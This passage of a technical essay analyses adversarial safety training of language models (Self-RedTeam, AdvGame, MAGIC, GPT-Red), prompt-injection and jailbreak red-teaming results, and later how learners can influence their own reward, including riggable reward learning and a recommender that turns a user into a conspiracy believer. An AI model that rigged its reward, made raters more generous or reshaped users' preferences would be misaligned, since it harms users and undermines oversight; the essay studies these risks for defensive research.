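Robust value is a fixed function of θ once developers have chosen the class of attackers and how a judge scores the defender's answers. Widening the class, for instance from single prompts to whole conversations, can lower robust value but never raise it. Changing the judge can raise or lower it.

### Two attacks and one guard

In the earlier example, the defender guards against attack A with probability q and against attack B otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for each attack that fails. A succeeds with probability 1 − q and B with probability q, so the defender's robust value is the smaller of q and 1 − q.

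| q | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If the attacker switches from A to B at q = 0.8, its success rate rises from 20% to 80%, although the defender does not change. The defender's robust value is 0.2 both before and after the switch.

The attack success rate during training therefore does not measure robustness, and it can rank defenders in the wrong order. The defender at q = 0.8 has a lower robust value than the defender at q = 0.5, but it looks better against an attacker that knows only A, because it loses 20% of the time instead of 50%. The success rate can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker is stuck, and it can rise because the attacker has found a weakness that was always there.

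The best policy against the current attacker is q = 1 while the attacker uses A and q = 0 while it uses B. The policy with the highest robust value is always q = 0.5.

### Danskin's theorem

If the attacker trains to an exact best response after every change in the defender, the reward is current-dependent, and the defender's expected return F(θ, g(θ)) equals V(θ). A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows that here the omitted term, the part of the full gradient that ordinary training leaves out, vanishes. Suppose that F and its gradient in θ are continuous, that the class of attackers is closed and bounded, and that exactly one attacker ψ* is worst for the defender at θ. Then V is differentiable at θ, and

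∇V(θ) = ∂F/∂θ, evaluated at ψ = ψ*

The omitted term contains the factor ∂F/∂ψ, the effect on the return of a small change in the attacker. When the worst attacker lies inside the class, this effect is zero, because otherwise some small change would make the attacker stronger. The theorem also covers worst attackers at the edge of the class. The omitted term remained in the earlier example of an answer that loses value as it becomes common, because the reward state there did not minimise the policy's return.

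At q = 0.8 the worst attack is B, against which the defender's return is 1 − q. That return has slope −1, as does V. At q = 0.5 both attacks are equally bad, so the theorem's condition fails and V has a kink. A more general version of the theorem covers such points, where the slope of V in any direction is the smallest slope in that direction among the defender's returns against the worst attacks. Here that is −1 whether q rises or falls, so either move makes the defender less robust.

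Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the theorem to justify a similar procedure for image classifiers. They searched for the small change to an image that most increased the classifier's loss, then updated the classifier on the altered image, treating that image as fixed.

Language-model attackers usually also pay a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. With this penalty, an attacker that can set every probability freely has a single best response. The frozen-reward gradient is then the gradient of a penalised robust value, in which the attacker minimises the defender's return plus its own penalty. With q = 0.6, an even-odds reference and a coefficient of 0.1, the attacker uses A about 12% of the time and the gradient is −0.76, which is the exact slope of the penalised value. The slope of the defender's return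 without the penalty is −1.18. The frozen-reward gradient omits the other −0.42, which arises because raising q also makes the attacker use B more often.

### When the attacker is only partly trained

A real attacker is a network trained for a limited number of steps. A stronger attacker may exist, so the defender's return against this one is only an upper bound on robust value. The gradient may also push the defender toward lower robust value. If the attacker is still using A when the defender reaches q = 0.8, training pushes q higher. At q = 0.9, the attack success rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the robust value has also fallen, from 0.2 to 0.1.

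An attacker can succeed almost as often as the best one and still push the model in the wrong direction. At q = 0.51, attack A succeeds 49% of the time and attack B succeeds 51% of the time. An attacker that always uses A has a success rate only two percentage points below the best response, but training against it moves q away from 0.5.

Partial training also makes the reward depend on training history, because the attacker's parameters reflect earlier versions of the defender. Letting the attacker learn much faster than the defender reduces this lag, but it doesn't help if the attacker has settled on a locally good strategy and stopped exploring.

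Danskin's theorem also requires the attacker's reward to be the exact opposite of the defender's. If the attacker is trained on a different reward, its best response generally does not minimise F, so the omitted term can no longer be left out.

### Four ways to set up the game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one network plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which uses two separate networks. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two networks but trains them in turns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trains one attacker against many defenders.

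| Method | Networks | Attacker's reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One for both roles | The defender's reward with the sign reversed, plus terms for format and for keeping the request's intent | Both roles together |
| AdvGame | One attacker, one defender | Its own goals, not the reversed reward | Both together |
| MAGIC | One attacker, one defender | The defender's reward with the sign reversed, plus a term for format | In turns, with the other side frozen |
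| GPT-Red | One attacker, many defenders | Success at a stated attack goal; no reward for invalid attacks | Attacker and defenders together |

The first three methods share a basic procedure. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. The defender responds to the rewritten prompt, and a judge model assesses the result. The defender should refuse harmful requests or offer a safe alternative, and give useful answers to harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

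GPT-Red mostly concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its task. The attacker can alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but it can test attacks on the defender before submitting one. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

Self-RedTeam's reward depends on the current policy, as in self-play against a copy. On prompts that the attacker rewrites, the main rewards of the two roles add up to zero for every θ. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise each role's rewards separately. They also send half of the requests to the defender without rewriting them, so part of the defender's objective never changes.

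MAGIC's alternating schedule gives each side a fixed objective while the other is frozen. This schedule would satisfy Danskin's condition if the attacker reached a unique best response before each defender update, but each side trains for a set number of steps, and the defender takes many steps before the attacker adapts. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

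### What an equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised zero-sum game, the defender answers every prompt safely. Harmful answers earn −1 in this game and safe ones earn at least 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send only that prompt, which would hold the defender's return to −1.
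3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium return is also −1.
4. But the defender could refuse every prompt and earn at least 0, so it was not at an equilibrium.

The proof requires a refusal to earn at least 0 on every prompt, including harmless ones. Self-RedTeam's actual reward is the sum of two terms: ±h for whether the response avoids harm, and ±f for whether it refuses only when appropriate. On a harmless prompt, a refusal therefore earns h − f and a harmful answer earns f − h. The proof requires the refusal's reward to be at least 0 and the harmful answer's to be negative, so it applies to this reward only if h is larger than f. If h and f are equal, the needless refusal and the harmful answer both earn 0.

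The proof also assumes that the defender's answer to a prompt is fixed, while language models sample their answers. Suppose the defender refuses one prompt, which earns 0, the best reward available there. On a second prompt, a helpful answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1, and the defender gives each half the time. The attacker sends only the first prompt. It would gain nothing by switching, because the average reward on the second prompt is also 0. The defender cannot gain by changing its answers either, because it already answers the first prompt as well as it can and never receives the second. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the defender would answer the second prompt harmfully half the time.

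Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best answer to every prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. If some safe fallback always earns at least 0, every answer this defender gives must also earn at least 0. They say that the Self-RedTeam theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. This is true when answers are sampled, but the expectation is over the answers to each prompt, and the theorem covers every prompt the attacker could send.

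Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues say. They treat the format and intent terms as constraints on the players, so the guarantee covers only attackers that obey those constraints. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. Gradient training has no direct way to enforce the stricter condition on prompts that never appear during training.

### Why reversing the reward can favour gibberish

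Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards, under which the attacker wins whenever the defender loses. The attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good safe alternative. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so the defender gets little practice against attacks that matter.

Self-RedTeam's reward could give the attacker an incentive to confuse the defender. With both weights set to 1, the attacker gets −2 when the defender refuses a harmful prompt and +2 when the defender gives a harmful answer. If the defender responds with gibberish and the judge labels it harmless but not a refusal, the attacker gets 0. An attacker that rarely draws a harmful answer would therefore score higher by causing gibberish than by being refused.

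AdvGame sets the attacker's goals by swapping the defender's goals for harmful and harmless requests, instead of reversing the sign of the defender's reward. On a harmful request, the defender earns reward for offering a safe alternative, and the attacker earns reward when the defender complies. On a harmless request, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish serves neither of the attacker's goals. The judge compares two outcomes at a time instead of scoring each one, and an attack that changes the intent of the request loses to one that preserves it.

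The drawback is that Danskin's theorem no longer applies. AdvGame trains its attacker to find prompts that make the defender confuse harmful requests with harmless ones, and these need not be the prompts on which the defender's reward is lowest. A defender could do well against the best AdvGame attacker and still produce gibberish on some prompts. This matters only if the robust value one cares about counts gibberish as a failure.

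### The objective moves but the best answers do not

Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's problem separates into one problem for each prompt. For each prompt and request, the best policy has the closed form given earlier for RLHF, which depends only on the reference model, the defender's reward and the strength of the KL penalty. The attacker determines how often each prompt comes up but does not change the best answer to it.

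The two-attack example behaves this way if the defender can guard against each attack separately. Suppose the defender stops attack A 90% of the time and attack B 20% of the time. When the attacker switches from A to B, the defender's return falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so the objective has changed. But stopping both attacks every time is optimal before and after the switch. In the original version, the optimum moved from q = 1 to q = 0 only because guarding more against one attack meant guarding less against the other.

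The attacker still affects what the defender learns. While the attacker sends only A, the defender gets no training on B, and its behaviour on B does not affect its return. An attacker that explores widely helps the defender find the common optimum.

A real network has limited capacity and uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training it to resist one kind of attack can make it worse at answering harmless questions that look similar. AdvGame lowered Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 98.8% to 69.9% on one benchmark, though it raised compliance from 84.4% to 88.0% on another. If a given network can't avoid such a trade-off, the best compromise changes with how often the attacker sends each kind of prompt.

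Generalisation can also help, because a defender that learns a general rule from attack A may resist attack B without having seen it. But the outcome then depends on which attacks the defender trained on, and cannot be predicted from the calculation for separate prompts.

Even with unlimited capacity, the defender's optimum can move because its input is only the rewritten prompt, which may not show whether the original request was harmful. Suppose harmful and harmless requests can produce the same prompt, and a correct decision earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. If 30% of the requests behind that prompt are harmful, complying is best and earns 0.7 on average. If the attacker raises that share to 70%, deflecting becomes best. Requiring the attacker to preserve a request's intent reduces this ambiguity but cannot remove it when people with different purposes would write the same prompt.

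### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

All four projects compared a learning attacker with a frozen one or with stored prompts. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 14B on stored prompts and another through self-play, with the same additional supervised training. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against the version trained on stored prompts and 37.2% against the self-play version. Part of this gain may come from extra data, since self-play produced about 50% more training samples. On another benchmark, whose prompts ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, the attack success rates were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

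In AdvGame, the attacker's learning mattered less than other parts of the method. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B after Paulus and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Persona prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
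| Samples come from the current networks | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, used here with ready-made attacks. In the full method, both the attacks and the answers used for training come from a running average of each network's past weights, so the training data depend on the run's history. Without this averaging (last row), the defender was much weaker. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging prevents the networks from overfitting to recent changes.

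In OpenAI's controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues report that defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker was also being trained. Defenders trained against frozen attackers were weaker, even when those attackers could test and refine their attacks on the defender first.

In MAGIC, by contrast, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against a Qwen2.5 7B defender trained with a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8% for the full method, in which the attacker also learns. But the defender trained with a frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of harmless prompts on another benchmark, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and was worse at following instructions. The learning attacker therefore produced a better balance between safety and usefulness.

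The effect on the attacker is clearer. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

A learning defender may not be enough to preserve this variety. In preliminary runs, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained with a single learning defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They attribute GPT-Red's greater variety to training against many defenders, especially defenders that resist different attacks. In one test with nine frozen defenders, an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each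 defender's weaknesses. These are OpenAI's own observations, and the evidence on diversity is largely qualitative.

The original AdvGame comparison does not settle whether sharing parameters is harmful. Paulus and colleagues argue that a network able to write harmful attacks is unsafe as a defender, and Wen and colleagues say that the two roles pull the weights in conflicting directions. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam separates the networks and changes the rewards, but keeps numerical scores and a similar training algorithm. On Qwen2.5 7B, its attack success rate was 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. Either the separate networks or the changed rewards could account for the lower rates.

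### Training success and tests by other attackers

GPT-Red's training curves resemble the two-attack example. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. In runs of the same kind, the defender's resistance to attacks, measured on separate tests, rose almost steadily. The attacker's success rate in training could therefore be the same at two points in a run even though the defender was much more robust at the second.

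Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. This is evidence against simple cycling, in which an attacker that learned attack B would forget attack A and do worse against defenders that had guarded against B. It is weaker evidence about the defender's robust value, because every attacker came from the same run.

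To train and test the production model GPT-5.6, OpenAI generated attacks with GPT-Red. It trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. On these stronger attacks and on tasks kept out of training, the model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks and could test them on the model first, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On one class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

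OpenAI trained the attacker, built most of the tests and reported the results. The two models also differ in much more than their training against GPT-Red. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against GPT-5.6 doesn't show how well an attacker trained specifically to break GPT-5.6 would do. GPT-Red could still adapt its attacks by trial and error, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks.

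One of three outside attack methods did better against AdvGame's defender than the attacker trained with it. Given ten attempts per request, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests against the Qwen defender. An automated search that used the defender's gradients succeeded on 25.3%. The search produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker never learned to write and which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of scope. Two methods that write readable attacks succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%, down from 45.0% and 48.8% before training. Training made the defender much more robust against the kind of attacker it trained with, but its worst-case performance was lower when unreadable attacks were included.

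By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender almost always gave harmless answers to the attacker it trained with. But a method that plans attacks over several conversational turns still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests across the three Qwen models tested, down from 76% to 88% before training. MAGIC reduced the success rate of attacks on a standard single-prompt benchmark from 36.5% to 2.3%, but a multi-turn attack still succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

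Wen and colleagues interpret a levelling-off in MAGIC's cross-play results as the game reaching an equilibrium. That may be true for the attacker they trained, but the results could also have levelled off because this attacker stopped finding new attacks. An equilibrium over all attackers is unlikely, since attack methods from outside the training succeed.

A low attack success rate under one judge may not carry over to another. On HarmBench requests without an added attack, the judge that supplied MAGIC's training reward rated 25.0% of the original model's responses harmful, and 1.9% of the trained defender's. In another test, apparently of the same kind, GPT-4o rated 25.6% and 13.4% harmful, respectively. Other details of the tests may differ, and the Self-RedTeam defender, which had a different training judge, shows a similar gap. But the two judges agree closely on the original model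 and disagree on both defenders.

### Lessons from Go

The rules of Go decide the winner, so a judge model's error cannot explain a loss. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that had learned mainly by self-play. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman settings.

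The main attack won by getting KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large ring-shaped group of stones, not by playing Go well in general. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong programs. KataGo's strength in self-play was therefore a poor measure of its robust value, which was close to the lowest possible. Training KataGo on the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

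*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-built positions to the training data, the second alternated between training adversaries and training the defender for nine rounds, and the third replaced the program's network architecture. Some defences worked against the attacks already discovered. But when the researchers froze each defender and trained a new adversary against it, the adversary won about 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the reliable attacks were new variants of the ring strategy.

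The nine-round defence is the closest parallel to MAGIC. It shows that a defender can hold the last training attacker to a low success rate and still lose to similar attackers. The defender had learned to beat the adversaries it had met without learning a rule that covered close variants of them. In the two-attack example, it would guard against A and B but lose to a slightly altered A.

Language models have one advantage over Go programs because they can decline to answer, while no move in Go is safe in every position. The equilibrium theorems depend on such a fallback. But a model that refuses everything is useless, and a prompt-injection defender has to read untrusted material to do its job. There are also far more possible prompts than legal moves in Go, which makes it harder to find every variant of an attack.

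*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern in language-model defences. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The GPT-Red paper cites this work as a reason for training stronger attackers. In a corresponding test of GPT-5.6, researchers would freeze the model, train several new attackers against it from different starting points, and report the highest success rate among them.

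## Whether a learner can be rewarded for changing its own reward

A defender that learns to block one attack pushes its attacker towards another, and a chatbot that people read every day may change what they like. In both cases the policy affects its own later reward, but ordinary policy-gradient training gives it no credit for that effect, because it follows the frozen-reward gradient. Training can still reinforce the effect in at least three ways, and a fourth is possible:

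1. Developers estimate the effect and add it to the update. Experiments on games and on a small language model show that this changes what the policy learns.
2. An outer loop compares several runs or checkpoints by the return they earn later and keeps the best. Experiments on toy problems show this.
3. One episode lasts long enough to include a change in the reward state, so the returns in that episode already reflect it. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, and a toy experiment shows it.
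4. The policy generalises from its training and acts to influence coming updates, although no update has rewarded it for doing so. This is a conjecture that the experiments on the other three do not test.

### Opponent shaping

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put the effect into the learning rule on purpose. Their method, LOLA, is the best-known form of opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to steer how other agents learn. Let two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected returns V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner follows ∇₁V₁, the gradient in θ₁ with θ₂ held still. A LOLA learner tries to raise the return it will get after its opponent has taken one ordinary learning step, η∇₂V₂. To first order, its update is

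∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how θ₁ changes the direction in which the opponent learns, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much the learner gains when the opponent changes. The extra term therefore accounts for the effect of the current θ₁ on the next reward state.

Foerster and colleagues tested it on the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. If the agents play a single round and cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are V₁ = −2 − p + 2q and V₂ = −2 − q + 2p. The opponent's slope, ∂V₂/∂q, is −1 whatever p is, so the extra term is zero and both agents learn to defect.

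In repeated rounds, an agent can react to what its opponent did. Suppose the first agent copies the opponent's last move with probability k and otherwise defects, while the opponent still cooperates with probability q. Over many rounds the average returns are

V₁ = −2 + (2 − k)q  and  V₂ = −2 + (2k − 1)q

Copying lowers the first agent's reward, so an ordinary learner lowers k. Once k is below ½, the opponent does better by defecting, and both end with a reward of −2. A learner that anticipates its opponent's update has an extra gradient term, 2η(2 − k), where η is the size of the step it expects the opponent to take. At k = 0.2 and q = 0.5 with η = 1, this term is 3.6, which outweighs the ordinary gradient of −0.5. So k rises, and once it passes ½ the opponent learns to cooperate. With η = 0.1 the extra term is only 0.36 and k still falls, so the result depends on the expected step size.

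In the experiments, both agents could react to the previous round's outcome. The table shows how often they learned tit-for-tat in 50 runs per setting. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

| Learners | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Two ordinary, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
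| Two LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

A LOLA learner paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.28, and its opponent averaged −1.54. Both did better than ordinary learners paired with each other, so shaping an opponent doesn't necessarily harm it.

The extra term also helps in zero-sum games. In the earlier game where one player lowers xy and the other lowers −xy, it adds −ηx to the update for x and −ηy to the update for y. If their steps are small enough, the players then spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it. In matching pennies, a simple zero-sum game, LOLA learners reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, while ordinary learners with exact gradients never did.

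LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself, and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable fixed points. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. In a game where agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time with access to the parameters and about 60% with estimates. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a newer method, Advantage Alignment, that builds the shaping into the weight on each action and works with more than two agents.

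### When the reward model and the policy anticipate each other

In online RLHF, ordinary updates ignore how the reward model and the policy affect each other, and researchers have tried to restore both effects.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) studies the nested version of RLHF described earlier. The reward model has to predict preferences well on the behaviour of the policy that is optimal under it, so its gradient includes the effect of the reward parameters on that policy. This effect is part of the reward model's update and gives the policy no credit for influencing its reward, so it is not the omitted term. In tests on simulated robots, with scripted teachers that sometimes made mistakes, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods such as PEBBLE. The convergence proof assumes a unique optimal policy and exact gradients.

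The added term can also favour a reward model for the wrong reason. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and choose at random between identical answers. The lowest possible prediction loss is 0.33 for a mixed pair and 0.69 for an identical pair. A policy that gives A half the time produces a mixed pair half the time, so the average loss is 0.51. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.63, although raters like its answers better. A reward model trained to account for its effect on the policy can therefore lower its loss by keeping the policy's answers easy to tell apart.

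Later methods mainly reduce the computation. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) replaces the inner optimisation with a penalty, so the algorithm uses only first-order gradients. *SAIL* writes the reward in terms of its own optimal policy, so one set of parameters serves as both. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the resulting loss, which is the prediction loss on pairs drawn from the policy being trained. *SAIL*'s three variants had higher win rates than DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that *SAIL* had no convergence guarantee, and finds that the unregularised loss has a favourable shape only locally.

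*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives the omitted term for the policy itself and shows that the full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient for a modified reward. The modified reward is each answer's score plus the amount by which the average score of the policy's outputs would rise if that answer had slightly more weight in the reward model's training data.

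An extreme example shows why this could help. The earlier policy has outputs normally distributed around μ, and the true reward is −(x − 2)². If the reward model is a single constant, refitted by least squares, every output gets the same score. The frozen-reward gradient is then zero, and a policy trained on it never moves from μ = 0. But the constant equals the average true reward, −(μ − 2)² − 1, so the omitted term is the slope of that average, which is 4 at μ = 0. With the straight-line reward model, the frozen-reward gradient was 4 and the omitted term was zero. Whenever a least-squares fit matches the average of its data, the full gradient is the gradient of the average true reward.

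The argument depends on raters scoring honestly. If the policy can make raters more generous, the full gradient rewards it for doing so. The argument also fails for preference pairs, which do not determine the average score. Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that follows the full gradient as self-correcting, because it avoids answers that the reward model overrates. But they note that an answer earns a bonus if training on it would make the reward model overrate it.

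Their practical method estimates how training on an answer would change that answer's own score, and adds this estimate to the score instead of computing the full term. One version bases the estimate on the simulated rater's true preferences, and another on the change between the last two versions of the reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds and compared it with standard iterated RLHF on 817 questions, with another model as judge. Excluding ties, the first version won 63.2% of comparisons and the second 54.6%.

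The extra information from the rater may explain much of the first result. The second result comes from a fairer comparison but is weak, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, which a two-sided test would roughly double. In smaller simulations, standard training was most likely to fail when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped substantially even without the correction.

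### An outer loop that selects by later reward

An outer training loop can reinforce a learner's effect on its own reward even when every update leaves that effect out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and experience.

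In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning algorithm counts only the immediate reward, so it should teach defection, and ordinary REINFORCE almost always did. Under population-based training with large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. The reward and the inner updates were the same, but the outer loop copied cooperating agents because they had higher scores.

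This happened even when the outer loop covered only one step at a time, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, overestimated the value of cooperating because of a similar correlation, even without an outer loop. The agents mostly tried cooperation during cooperative periods, when rewards were higher anyway. Three of five runs settled at 80% to 90% cooperation although the algorithm ignored future reward, so ignoring it does not always hide the incentive.

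Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that another learner receives the benefit of each action. If a cooperator and a defector trade places at every step, the cooperator always follows a defection and gets −1, while the defector always follows a cooperation and gets +0.5, so selection favours defection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation reached up to 20%.

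The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article raised users' interest in its topic and changed which users came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and shifted the mix of users faster. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy. Because the simulation had these effects built in, it shows that selection can amplify them but doesn't show how large they are on a real platform.

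Choosing among RLHF runs can have the same effect if each run's own raters score it, because a run with generous raters then has an advantage. A shared judge that none of the runs has influenced would remove that advantage.

### Rewards learned within an episode

An outer loop is unnecessary if the reward changes during the episode. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces *ShapeLLM*, a method in which each trial contains several episodes and the opponents update their parameters between episodes. The shaping agent sees a summary of the whole trial. The opponents' learning is part of this agent's environment, so the agent can learn to influence it without LOLA's extra term.

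Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study the same situation for a reward function that the agent learns as it acts. A learning process, in their sense, assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. They define two properties:

- The process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point on. Otherwise it is riggable.
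- The process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment that fixes the reward and that the agent cannot change. Otherwise it is influenceable.

An example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The type of process depends on what each parent would say.

| Parents' answers | Process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
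| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is 50% either way, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides |
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the answer by picking the parent |

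Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable, as the second row shows. Each unriggable process still has the same expected rewards, and so the same best policy, as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of possible environments.

If an agent's reward-learning process is riggable, the agent can knowingly do worse by every reward function it might adopt. Suppose becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, becoming a doctor earns a reward of 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal.

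| Choice | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Answer | Return the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The agent would score 1 more under either goal by asking the father, but it asks the mother because her answer gives it the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads an agent to choose an option that is worse under every goal, while any riggable process does so under some relabelling of the reward functions.

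Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

In a small grid world, Q-learning found such strategies by itself. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking and went straight for the money, because without an answer it counted half of each reward. By its own count, it earned 4.9, but under the doctor's reward it earned −0.1, when 0.9 was possible. A counterfactual version, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said under a default policy, went straight for the doctor's reward. The drawback is that designers must settle much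 of the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

A refitted reward model has the same weakness if the refit happens within an episode, because the policy's outputs help determine the next reward. In ordinary RLHF, an episode is a single answer or conversation, and it ends before the next refit.

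### People who change

The person who gives the reward can also change within an episode. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of an environment so that actions can change a person's reward function as well as the state. In their main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores this at −100 per step before he believes and at +100 afterwards. The best policy depends on whose judgement counts:

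| Whose judgement counts | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Show him conspiracies if there are three or more steps |
| Bob's at the end | Show him conspiracies, even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keep him one |
| Both versions of Bob must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Do nothing |

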